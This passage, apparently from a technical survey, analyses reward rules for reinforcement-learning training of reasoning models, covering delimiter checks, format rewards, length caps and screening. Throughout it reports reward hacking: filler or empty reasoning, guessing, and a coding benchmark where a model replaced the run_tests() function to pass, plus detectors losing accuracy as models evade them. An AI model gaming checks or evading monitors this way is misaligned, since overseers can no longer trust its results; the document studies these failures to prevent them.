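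The evidence for wider misbehavior is weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a reward-hacking model from OpenAI's o3-mini family and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment. The researchers then used three deception tests to look for subtler effects and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behavior. On the main measure's prompts, the fine-tuned GPT-4o also showed more activity in an internal feature that the paper associates with a toxic persona.

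These experiments concern programming and other tasks, and none of the results described here comes from training a model to exploit a delimiter rule. The difference could matter because a model trained under the zero-reward rule usually isn't told how the reward works, whereas the prompts in the set of 8,993 tasks explain it and give the model enough information to tell whether a hack can succeed. A model trained under the rule may leave its reasoning block empty only because GRPO reinforced that layout, without learning anything general about exploiting rewards.

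A layout habit can still spread between tasks and do damage there, as the boxed format did in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

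## Does strict format checking help, and what does it cost?

None of the experiments discussed here compares training with and without the check for repeated delimiters while keeping everything else fixed. In the closest experiments, researchers removed either a penalty on a different kind of repeated token or an entire format reward. Others report results under a strict format rule, usually without a lenient version for comparison.

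### Removing a penalty on repeated tokens

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *ATLAS*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images and gave it five new "functional" tokens, each standing for an operation such as drawing a line or marking a region. Writing a token is meant to help the model reason as if the line or marking were there, although no software draws it.

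The reward gave credit for a right answer, a correct format and the use of functional tokens, and it penalized long responses and too many functional tokens. Guo and colleagues removed three of these terms one at a time and measured accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

| Term removed | Accuracy on BLINK | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | |
| Format credit | 50.0% | Final answers were less reliably parseable |
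| Length penalty | 49.2% | Responses grew 43.8% longer |
| Penalty on excess functional tokens | 47.0% | Up to 18.7 functional tokens per response |

Removing the penalty on excess tokens hurt performance the most. Without it, the model used about four times the normal average of 4.8 functional tokens per response. The 1.3-point fall without the format credit is harder to interpret because the results include no margin of error.

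Guo and colleagues say that the model repeated functional tokens because doing so increased its usage credit. But they define that credit as a fixed amount for a right answer with at least one functional token, so more tokens shouldn't increase it. Either the training code rewarded each token, or something else encouraged the repetition, possibly an extra term in their training method that strengthens the updates on functional tokens. If that term was the cause, repetition can increase during training even when the reward doesn't rise with each copy.

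The experiment shows that a penalty on repetition can protect accuracy, but this penalty differs from the zero-reward rule. It starts only above a threshold, grows with each extra token and stops at a maximum. A reasonable response may contain several functional tokens but needs only one ‹/think›. The usage credit also rewarded the model for writing functional tokens, while a second ‹/think› usually earns no credit.

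### Removing the whole format reward

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a format reward that included a check for repeated tags. Their method trains a model on many prompt templates at once, each with its own format reward. One template asks for reasoning and answer tags, another for free-form working, and another for a separate block in which the model checks its solution.

For a typical template with four tags, each tag adds 0.25 if it appears exactly once and nothing if it is missing or repeated. A right answer adds 1. A right answer scores 2 if every tag appears exactly once and 1.75 if it has an extra ‹/think›, while a wrong answer with every tag appearing exactly once scores 1. The code doesn't check the order of the tags, because the models learned the order anyway. In some templates it counts a tag only together with the line breaks around it, so a second ‹/think›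 in the middle of a line would not be counted.

Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with and without these format rewards, using the same 13 templates. With the rewards, the model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. Without them, accuracy was consistently lower, and after about 1,500 steps it dropped sharply and didn't recover.

This is good evidence that a format reward can help, but the benefit probably depends on the mixture of templates. Lu and colleagues read the responses from the run without format rewards and found that the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions to everything. The format rewards kept the responses varied, which was the purpose of the method. A recipe with a single template has no such variety to preserve. The experiment also removed every format reward at once, so we can't tell from it how much the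 exactly-once condition contributed.

### When a strict rule backfires

The same researchers advise against strict rules. They found that adding simple format rewards to the accuracy reward often worked best, while complex conditions and regular expressions could reduce accuracy.

Their example is a rule meant to stop a model from writing gibberish after its answer. A response got the format credit only if no more than 70 characters, about a dozen words, followed its last boxed answer. The rule led to early collapse and much worse performance, although they give no figures. A model could also get around it by writing any amount of gibberish and then adding another box at the end, because the rule only counts text after the last box.

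*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* contains two similar failures. A language model wrote 50 candidate reward functions, and the researchers tested each by adding it to the same three basic rewards. With the basic rewards alone, a 3-billion-parameter model got 43.8% of the GSM8K test questions right.

One candidate gave 3 points for a reasoning block of 100 to 400 characters and subtracted 1 point otherwise. Accuracy fell to 9.4% because the model cut its working short on problems that needed more. Another candidate subtracted 1 point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning block, to discourage the model from copying it there. The model learned to avoid writing the correct number while reasoning and then had to guess, so accuracy fell to 5.5%.

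All three rules restrict text that a good solution may need. A limit of one ‹/think› rarely does, since a model can put any amount of reasoning before its only closing tag. These failures are therefore weak evidence against counting delimiters, and better evidence against adding limits on length or content to the count.

### Strict rules that worked

Both Mistral and Tang et al. trained large models with strict format rules. Tang et al.'s stricter layout stopped the kind of trailing gibberish that the 70-character cap was meant to prevent.

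The difference may come from what each rule requires. A model can satisfy Tang and colleagues' rule by closing its answer and stopping, however long the answer is. The 70-character cap also rejects a useful explanation after the box. The models also differed greatly in size, with at least 104 billion parameters in one case and probably a few billion at most in the other.

Tang and colleagues' choice also fits the advice to keep format rewards additive. Their layout rule is strict, but a response that fails it loses only the format point and can still earn the point for a right answer. *Magistral* uses a simpler layout but gives no reward to a response that breaks it.

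A heavy penalty can also work on smaller models. Xin, Liu and colleagues (*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, 2025) trained mathematics models with a reward that did not depend on whether the answers were right. A response earned 1 point for a box containing valid mathematics, plus up to 1 point for being about half the maximum length. A response without a valid box could score at most 0.

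With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for the same model trained on correct answers. Breaking the format didn't let the model avoid the length penalty, because a badly formatted response close to the length limit still scored below 0. However, the training curves cover only about 100 steps, which might be too few to reveal a slow collapse. The collapses that Lu and colleagues saw in ordinary GRPO and a variant of it took roughly 400 to 1,500 steps.

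*InftyThink+* has no separate format reward, but in practice it enforces the format strictly. The model has at most five rounds, and if it breaks the layout in any of them, the attempt ends there, normally without an answer to grade. All the rounds share one reward, so the first two also lose their credit if the model makes a mistake in the third.

This works like the zero-reward rule, except that the parser enforces it. It covers repeated delimiters only if the parser rejects them. The approach also relies on fine-tuning the model beforehand, as *InftyThink+* did with examples in the required layout. Reinforcement learning with only a correctness reward then raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.5% to 50.9% on the 2024 AIME. That model evidently didn't need a separate format reward, but a model that had never seen the layout might have failed too often to learn it.

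| Rule | What the layout must contain | What a failure costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | One pair of reasoning tags, then a box or code block | The whole reward | Mistral's first reasoning models |
| Tang and colleagues | Reasoning block, answer tags, end-of-sequence token | The format point, half the maximum | Trailing gibberish stopped |
| Xin and colleagues | A box with valid mathematics | Any chance of a positive score | Better average than training on correct answers |
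| *InftyThink+* | A layout the parser can follow in every round | Normally the whole reward | Large gain in accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues, tag count | Each tag exactly once | A quarter of the format credit per tag in a four-tag template | Better accuracy than without format rewards |
| Lu and colleagues, 70-character cap | Little text after the last box | All the format credit | Early collapse |

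What a rule forbids seems to matter more than the size of the penalty. Three rules that can withhold the whole reward worked, while the collapse happened under a rule that withheld only the format credit. This conclusion is tentative because the recipes also differ in their models, data and training methods, and most have no lenient version for comparison.

### How a format score misleads

A model can almost always follow the required layout and still get most answers wrong. In the clearest example, another candidate from the search for reward functions gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and fewer points for a correct answer with more. The model ended up writing an almost empty reasoning block followed by an arbitrary number. The parser could extract an answer from 99.3% of its responses, but only 3.0% of the answers were right.

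One of the basic rewards in that run gave half a point for each tag that appeared exactly once and subtracted a full point for each tag that was missing or repeated. This penalty on repeated tags was active throughout but did not stop the reasoning from disappearing.

A small open experiment shows what can happen when only format earns reward. A researcher trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 GSM8K problems and asked it to put its final answer in answer tags. The table shows the change during training under three rewards.

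| Reward | Responses with correct format | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Right answer only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Right answer (70%) and format (30%) | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With the format-only reward, the score rose to its maximum while the model's accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The model may have learned to produce the tags without doing the working first. The model trained with the combined reward avoided this loss and was almost as accurate as the one rewarded only for right answers. These are single runs with 50 test problems, so small differences between them mean little, but the fall in accuracy with the format-only reward is too large to dismiss.

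Xin and colleagues also rewarded models only for a valid box, but got nearly the opposite result. For about 15 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers. It then stalled, while the other model kept improving.

| Model | Before training | Format-only reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
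| Llama 3.1 variant, 8 billion | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |

On average across three mathematics benchmarks, the format-only reward produced about 91% of the gain from correctness training on the Qwen model, but only about 59% on the Llama model and 44% on Mathstral.

Xin and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Before training, the Qwen model could solve 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but it often failed to present an answer properly. On the same problems, format-only training raised the share of responses with a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3% and the share of right answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. The two gains are similar in size, so much of the apparent improvement in mathematics may have come from answers that the parser could now read.

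This may also explain why the two experiments differed. Learning to box an answer helps a model that already solves most problems but presents the results badly. The half-billion-parameter model had much less ability hidden by poor formatting, and its format reward didn't require the text in the tags to be valid mathematics.

Some repetition also disappears without a rule against it. At the start of training, Xin and colleagues' models produced highly repetitive text, largely because they stacked one answer box after another. Within 15 steps, this problem had disappeared in both the run that rewarded format and length and the run that rewarded only correct answers, although neither reward explicitly limited the number of boxes. A repeated ‹/think› might fade in the same way if it is just a habit the model had before training, but it would not if it gives the model a second attempt.

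### Checking with a second parser

A simple way to separate format from ability is to grade the same responses again with a more lenient parser. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* includes this check. The strict parser reads only the text in the solution tags. If it finds nothing, the lenient parser falls back on numbers elsewhere in the response.

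| Rewards used in training | Strict parser | Flexible parser |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rewards plus five discovered rewards | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Basic rewards plus three discovered rewards | 58.5% | 67.7% |

Under the strict parser, the model trained with more rewards seemed clearly better at mathematics, but the gap disappeared under the flexible parser. The other model solved the problems about as well, but it often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

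The choice of second parser matters. In the small open experiment, the researcher used a language model to identify the final answer in 500 responses, of which 140 were correct. A parser that read only the answer tags recognized 44 of the 140. One that accepted the correct number anywhere in the response recognized 135, but it also accepted 57 wrong responses whose working contained that number. Taking the last number in the response was the best compromise. It recognized 128 correct responses and accepted 5 wrong ones.

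A strict parser can also make training look more successful than it is. When the researcher rewarded right answers in the correct tags, the share of responses that met both conditions rose from 10% to 27%, but most of that gain was probably in formatting. Use of the tags rose from 41.7% to 89%. In a separate test on 50 problems, a language-model judge that didn't depend on the tags scored the trained model at 48% and the untrained one at 46%, a difference of one problem.

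### Checking whether the reasoning matters

Reading a sample of responses can reveal empty reasoning blocks, which a second parser can't detect if the answer is right. It also catches copied placeholders and reasoning that has moved to the answer section. Samples should include high-scoring responses as well as failures, because a successful exploit gets a high score. But reading can't establish whether plausible reasoning influenced the answer.

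TRACE, a method for detecting hidden reward hacking, tests this by cutting the reasoning short. It measures how little of the reasoning a model needs in order to get the reward:

1. Take a response and keep only the first part of its reasoning, for example the first 10%.
2. Make the model answer at once from that partial reasoning, and record the average reward over several attempts.
3. Repeat this with larger parts, up to the whole reasoning block.
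4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

If a model can't answer a problem until it has done 80% of its reasoning, and always answers correctly after that, the area is 0.2. If it can give the rewarded answer before any reasoning, the area is 1. A large area suggests that the model is using a shortcut and that the text between the delimiters contributes little.

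A high area may also mean that the question is easy. A capable model can add 5 and 4 without any reasoning, so its area would be close to 1 even though it isn't exploiting anything. Comparing the model with an earlier version on the same problems helps separate the two cases. If the area rises sharply during training on problems that used to need long reasoning, the new responses are worth inspecting.

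The forced answer also has to be short. If the test inserts ‹/think› and lets the model continue, the model may do the missing reasoning in the answer section, and the reasoning block will then look unnecessary. Supplying the beginning of the answer, such as an open box, makes this less likely.

To test whether a model stops reasoning too early, an evaluator can remove the closing delimiter, make the model continue reasoning, and compare the new answers with the old ones. If accuracy rises, the model was stopping too early. Cutting the reasoning can't test this, because it only shows whether the model needed what it wrote.

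## What can be added to the rule or used in its place?

The zero-reward rule only counts delimiters, so it doesn't check whether a completion ends properly, how long it is, or whether the reasoning block contains any reasoning. Engineers can cover some of these gaps by adding terms to the reward, changing how training handles faulty completions, or restricting what the model can generate. Researchers have tested several of these remedies in training, but usually together with other changes.

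### A penalty for not finishing

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, trained models to answer questions about charts, tables and geometric figures, and gave stopping its own term in the reward:

$$R = C + 0.1\,F - 0.3\,U$$

*C* is 1 for a right answer, and *F* is 1 for a correctly boxed answer. *U* is 0 if the model ends its response normally with a final boxed answer, and 1 otherwise. A response that reaches the 4,096-token cap loses 0.3 even if it contains a box earlier.

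Like the end-of-sequence requirement that Tang and colleagues adopted, this term discourages endless text after an answer. It doesn't reward short reasoning as such, because 100-token and 4,000-token responses score the same if both finish. A right answer scores at least 0.6 more than a wrong one, because the two smaller terms together can change the difference by at most 0.4.

However, the stopping term can encourage guessing, because it scores a wrong answer 0.3 higher if the response finishes than if it gets cut off. Suppose full reasoning finishes within the cap 80% of the time and is then right 70% of the time. If a cut-off response earns nothing for format, the expected reward is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.7) − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.58. Closing the reasoning early earns 0.1 plus the chance of being right, so it gives a higher expected reward once that chance exceeds 48%. Without the stopping term, the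 threshold would be 54%.

One of the examples in *A-RSI* looks like a guess of this kind. The model had to work out how many times larger one square in a rectangle is than another. Before training, it tried one layout after another until it ran out of the 8,192 tokens allowed in the test. After training, it still couldn't find a consistent layout, but it wrote that it had to accept a ratio of 25, which was correct.

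Much of the measured improvement came from the models finishing their responses more often. Over 100 early updates, accuracy rose by 1.22 points, almost entirely because the share of cut-off responses fell from 17.2% to 12.3%. Over the whole run, a Qwen model gained 4.40 points across 11 benchmarks, but the questions it finished both before and after training contributed −0.75 points. For another model, MiMo, such questions contributed 0.99 of a 1.63-point gain. The researchers plan a run without the stopping term but have no results yet, so it isn't clear how much of this the term caused.

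### A minimum length for the reasoning block

The 100-character minimum in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* rules out an empty reasoning block. It also rules out some honest ones. For the sum of 5 and 4, the reasoning "I start with 5 and add 4, which gives 9." is only 40 characters long, so it would lose the format point. This sentence would pass:

```
I will think about this carefully, step by step, and then check the result before I give the answer.
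```

It has exactly 100 characters and fits any question. A higher minimum would only require more filler, as Mule and colleagues found when their model repeated sentences to reach 600 characters.

The evidence for the minimum length is indirect, because the researchers removed the whole format reward and not the minimum alone. Without the reward, models often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, particularly with the smallest model and in languages such as Thai and Swahili. We can't tell whether the minimum had prevented any of this. A minimum of a few characters would catch an empty block without rejecting short but genuine reasoning, though a single word could satisfy it.

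### A cap on the whole completion

With a length penalty on the whole completion, a model can't gain by moving its reasoning past ‹/think›, but it can still gain by cutting the reasoning short.

The simplest version is a cap on length, with zero reward for any completion that exceeds it. Earlier recipes with strict caps often reduced accuracy, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attributed to the training algorithm rather than the cap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a cap of 4,000 tokens and identified three problems.

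**Noisy advantages.** Early in training, many responses exceeded the length cap and scored 0, however good their reasoning was. Tightening the cap from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the average variance of the advantages from 0.29 to 0.40, which made GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation less reliable. The researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Accuracy then began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than with standard GRPO at a similar length.

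GRPO's clipping rule, which limits each update, affected only about 1% of tokens. Many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so the model explored less and its responses became less varied. Raising the upper clipping limit kept these words in the updates.

Too many groups of 16 responses had uniform scores. At the start, all 16 responses scored 0 for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, about 40% of prompts had only right answers, mostly easy questions with short responses. Response length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. To fix this, uniform groups were discarded and new prompts were sampled until the batch was full.

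With all three changes, the model's average response shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from 55.4% to 55.6%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 29.8% to 34.4% with responses 77% shorter. But the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a cap of 6,000 tokens fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, which the researchers attribute to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model.

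These findings are relevant to repeated delimiters because the zero-reward rule also gives zero to completions that may contain good reasoning. It can therefore produce noisy advantages and uniform groups, so the same changes should help, though *DLER* didn't test them with this rule.

A length cap still lets the model end its reasoning early, but it creates less pressure to do so than a per-token penalty. Reasoning below the cap is not penalized, so stopping early only helps when the model might otherwise hit the cap.

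### Charging less for some reasoning

A length penalty can also treat different kinds of reasoning differently. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, started from a recipe that already penalized selected tokens in correct responses. They trained a small text classifier to label each chunk of reasoning as setting up constraints, carrying out calculations, changing approach, or some combination of these. The classifier then adjusted the existing penalty:

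- A chunk that only sets up constraints gets 0.9 times the usual penalty.
- A chunk that repeats an earlier sentence of at least eight words, numbers or operators gets 1.1 times the usual penalty.
- The chunk that contains the closing delimiter or the final-answer marker keeps the usual penalty, and so does everything after it.

If a correct response fills half the available length, the usual penalty is 0.05 per affected token, out of a reward of 1.1. The adjustments change the penalty to 0.045 or 0.055.

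The closing delimiter is protected, so ‹/think› can't be penalized for repetition near it. This is sensible, because a model that learned to avoid ‹/think› might never finish its reasoning. But a second ‹/think› would also go unpenalized, because it would fall in the protected region and because a lone delimiter is far too short to count as a repeated sentence.

The measured benefit was small. On 1,379 questions, the average response shrank by 3.13%, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, and single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 62.07%. Without the classifier's discounts, increasing the penalty for repeated sentences saved only about 10 tokens per response, so most of the saving depended on the discounts. The method may help save tokens without losing accuracy, but it can't replace a delimiter check.

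### Dropping a completion instead of penalizing it

Training can also leave a faulty completion out of the update, which researchers often call screening or masking. The example uses the earlier group of eight with *Magistral*'s scores, and the right-hand column assumes that the code removes the two repeaters before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation.

| Completion | Advantage with zero reward | Advantage with screening |
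|---|---|---|
| Clean and right (3) | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| Right, with a repeat (2) | −0.90 | None |
| Clean and wrong (3) | −0.68 | −1.00 |

Screening avoids punishing sound reasoning for one extra delimiter, and it still fully penalizes wrong answers. When the only right answers repeat a delimiter, screening leaves a uniform group that has no effect, instead of one that favors the wrong answers. However, it does not directly discourage the extra delimiter.

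For a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems and left a loophole in the scoring. The tests ran through a function, `run_tests()`, that the model could replace with its own version. A passing solution earned 3 points and a correctly formatted code block earned 0.5. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it used the loophole in about 79% of its responses to test problems.

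The researchers then added detectors for the hack. In some runs, a flagged response lost its 3 points. In others, the training code screened it out. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced the hacking rate to about 0%, while under screening it was 0.9% and slowly rising. Under screening, attempts to replace the function that didn't count as full hacks also became more common. Models trained with either method were better at programming than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

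Detector errors had different costs under the two methods:

| | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| A missed hack | Can make hacking pay on average | Gets full reward, with more influence as the batch shrinks |
| An honest response flagged by mistake | Discourages good code | Wastes a sample |
| Runs in which hacking rose above 20% | 1 | 4 |
| Programming accuracy at equal detector accuracy | Lower | 2.3 points higher |

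The one penalty run that failed used a detector with 90% accuracy. A hack earned 0.5 points nine times out of ten and 3.5 points otherwise, an average of 0.8, which was still more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest responses that the detector flagged by mistake.

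A delimiter count detects repeated tags with essentially no errors, so the closest comparison is with the perfect detector, and that comparison favors the penalty. The count is less reliable at detecting second attempts, since a model can make one without repeating a tag. If the count misses one in ten successful second attempts, and those missed earn 1, the average reward for a successful second attempt is 0.1, more than a wrong answer earns under the simplest version of the rule.

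Training against a detector may also teach a model to avoid it. In the benchmark's runs where the model learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, but there were too few runs to establish why. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also tests penalties on Qwen3-4B, and adds medical conversations in which agreeing with the user earns reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third test setting, writing biographies, and gives evasion as a reason to study how to use detectors in training.

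The case for screening is stronger when a completion hits a length cap, because the model might have answered correctly with more tokens. *DAPO* (2025) found that poorly chosen rewards for such completions add noise and can disrupt training. It first tried screening them out, then proposed a penalty based on length. By contrast, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several ways of screening and found that giving cut-off completions negative advantages made the model use fewer tokens and preserved its ability to improve later with a higher cap.

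As a compromise for coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) screens out some of the responses that reach the maximum length, but only if they aren't wrong and their last 128 tokens don't repeat the 128 before them. A response stuck in a loop therefore still gets a penalty. A repeated delimiter is more like a loop than an answer cut off by the length limit, because raising the limit wouldn't fix it.

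### Blocking the delimiter during sampling

The software that generates text can block a second delimiter. Once the model has written ‹/think›, the software sets the probability of that token to zero and rescales the others. Every completion then passes the delimiter count, as long as the model doesn't spell out the tag in ordinary characters.

The block hides the behavior from the reward without removing the model's tendency to do it. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of writing ‹/think› again after a wrong answer. The block makes it write something else, so no completion gets a zero for the repeat and nothing directly lowers the 40%. The probability may still drift, since making the substitute token more likely makes the alternatives less likely. But if engineers later run the model without the block, the second ‹/think› can return. The block also doesn't prevent a second attempt, because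 the model can write "Wait" and give another answer without any tag.

The block also creates a mismatch in training. In this example, it raises a token's probability from 30% to 50%. If the training code still uses 30%, it calculates updates for a distribution other than the one that produced the text.

Generation can be stopped at the first closing delimiter, but only if that delimiter comes last, as ‹/answer› does. Stopping at ‹/think› would cut off the answer. This approach saves tokens and prevents trailing gibberish. But the model gets the same reward whether it was about to stop or about to write another thousand words, and it may never learn to end its own completion.

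During training, stopping generation at the second ‹/think› is better than blocking the token. The completion will score zero whatever follows, so stopping there saves compute, and the model still gets the penalty. Blocking is more useful in a finished product, where the software that reads the output needs a predictable layout.

A general repetition penalty is common but riskier, because it lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, including those the format requires. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested it on JSON, a data format that repeats braces, commas and quotation marks. A coding model with 7 billion parameters produced valid output for 97% of 200 real-world specifications without the penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1, and only 23% with a penalty of 1.3.

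The mechanism is easy to calculate. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the usual penalty divides a positive score by its setting *θ*. If a required brace has score *z* and the best alternative, which hasn't appeared yet, is lower by *g*, the alternative wins when

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

With a score of 20 and a penalty of 1.3, the right side is about 4.6. The model would then choose the wrong token even if the brace had been almost 100 times as likely before the penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, it would do so only if the brace had been less than about 6 times as likely.

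Hollows found that applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw scores restored valid output to 97% at the same setting. This version also suppresses repetition less, so the same setting is a weaker penalty.

These results don't count against the zero-reward rule, because a repetition penalty works differently. The penalty changes how each token is chosen as the model writes, applies to every repeated token and doesn't train the model. The rule scores the finished completion during training and applies only to a few named delimiters, each of which should appear once. The measurement does matter to anyone who uses a repetition penalty when sampling from a reasoning model. If the instructions contain ‹/think› and the software counts them as earlier text, the penalty applies even to the first ‹/think› the model writes, so the model may reason for longer than it otherwise would.

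### A combined rule

The following specification combines the compatible remedies. It assumes that the model has already learned the layout from fine-tuning and so doesn't need a separate reward for format.

```
while generating:
    stop at the second copy of any delimiter
    stop when the whole completion reaches the length cap

function reward(completion, reference):
    if the completion has no end-of-sequence token:
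        return 0

    tags = find_tags(completion)
    if tags ≠ [‹think›, ‹/think›, ‹answer›, ‹/answer›]:
        return 0
    if there is text outside the two blocks:
        return 0

    answer = everything between ‹answer› and ‹/answer›
    if answer is a single complete answer and matches reference:
        return 1
    return 0

for each group of completions:
    if all rewards are equal:
        discard the group and sample another prompt
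    otherwise:
        subtract the group's average reward

divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch
```

The function `find_tags` should both count the tags and split the text, and it should ignore differences such as capitalization.

The specification requires a normal ending but doesn't include the −0.3 penalty from *A-RSI*, because a model close to the cap could escape it by repeating a delimiter. Under the specification, a cut-off completion, a repeated delimiter and a wrong answer all score 0.

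The strict answer check prevents the model from listing several answers or reasoning in the answer section. *A-RSI* provides some evidence that such a check is worthwhile. Its original checker accepted answers such as the right option followed by an alternative on 110 multiple-choice questions written into a test set. A stricter version handled every specified case correctly and changed only one score among 3,760 real multiple-choice responses. However, the strict check also rules out a worked solution in the answer section. A recipe that needs one could use a limit for each question, as Gan and colleagues do.

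For the sum of 5 and 4, the rule gives these scores:

| Completion | Reward |
|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning, then 9 | 1 |
| Answers 8, reopens the reasoning, then answers 9 | 0 |
| An empty block, then "5 and 4 make 8. Wait, 9" | 0 |
| Genuine reasoning, then "8, or possibly 9" | 0 |
| Genuine reasoning, then 9, then gibberish | 0 |
| The 100-character filler sentence, then 9 | 1 |

The last row shows the exploit that remains. A model can write filler, or nothing at all, close the block once and guess. Because the reward doesn't fall with each token, this beats full reasoning less often than it would under a length penalty, but it still does when full reasoning might not fit under the cap. If full reasoning finishes half the time and is then right 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.35, while a guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.40. A higher cap would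 make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't help on questions where reasoning doesn't improve the answer, because filler and genuine reasoning get the same reward there.
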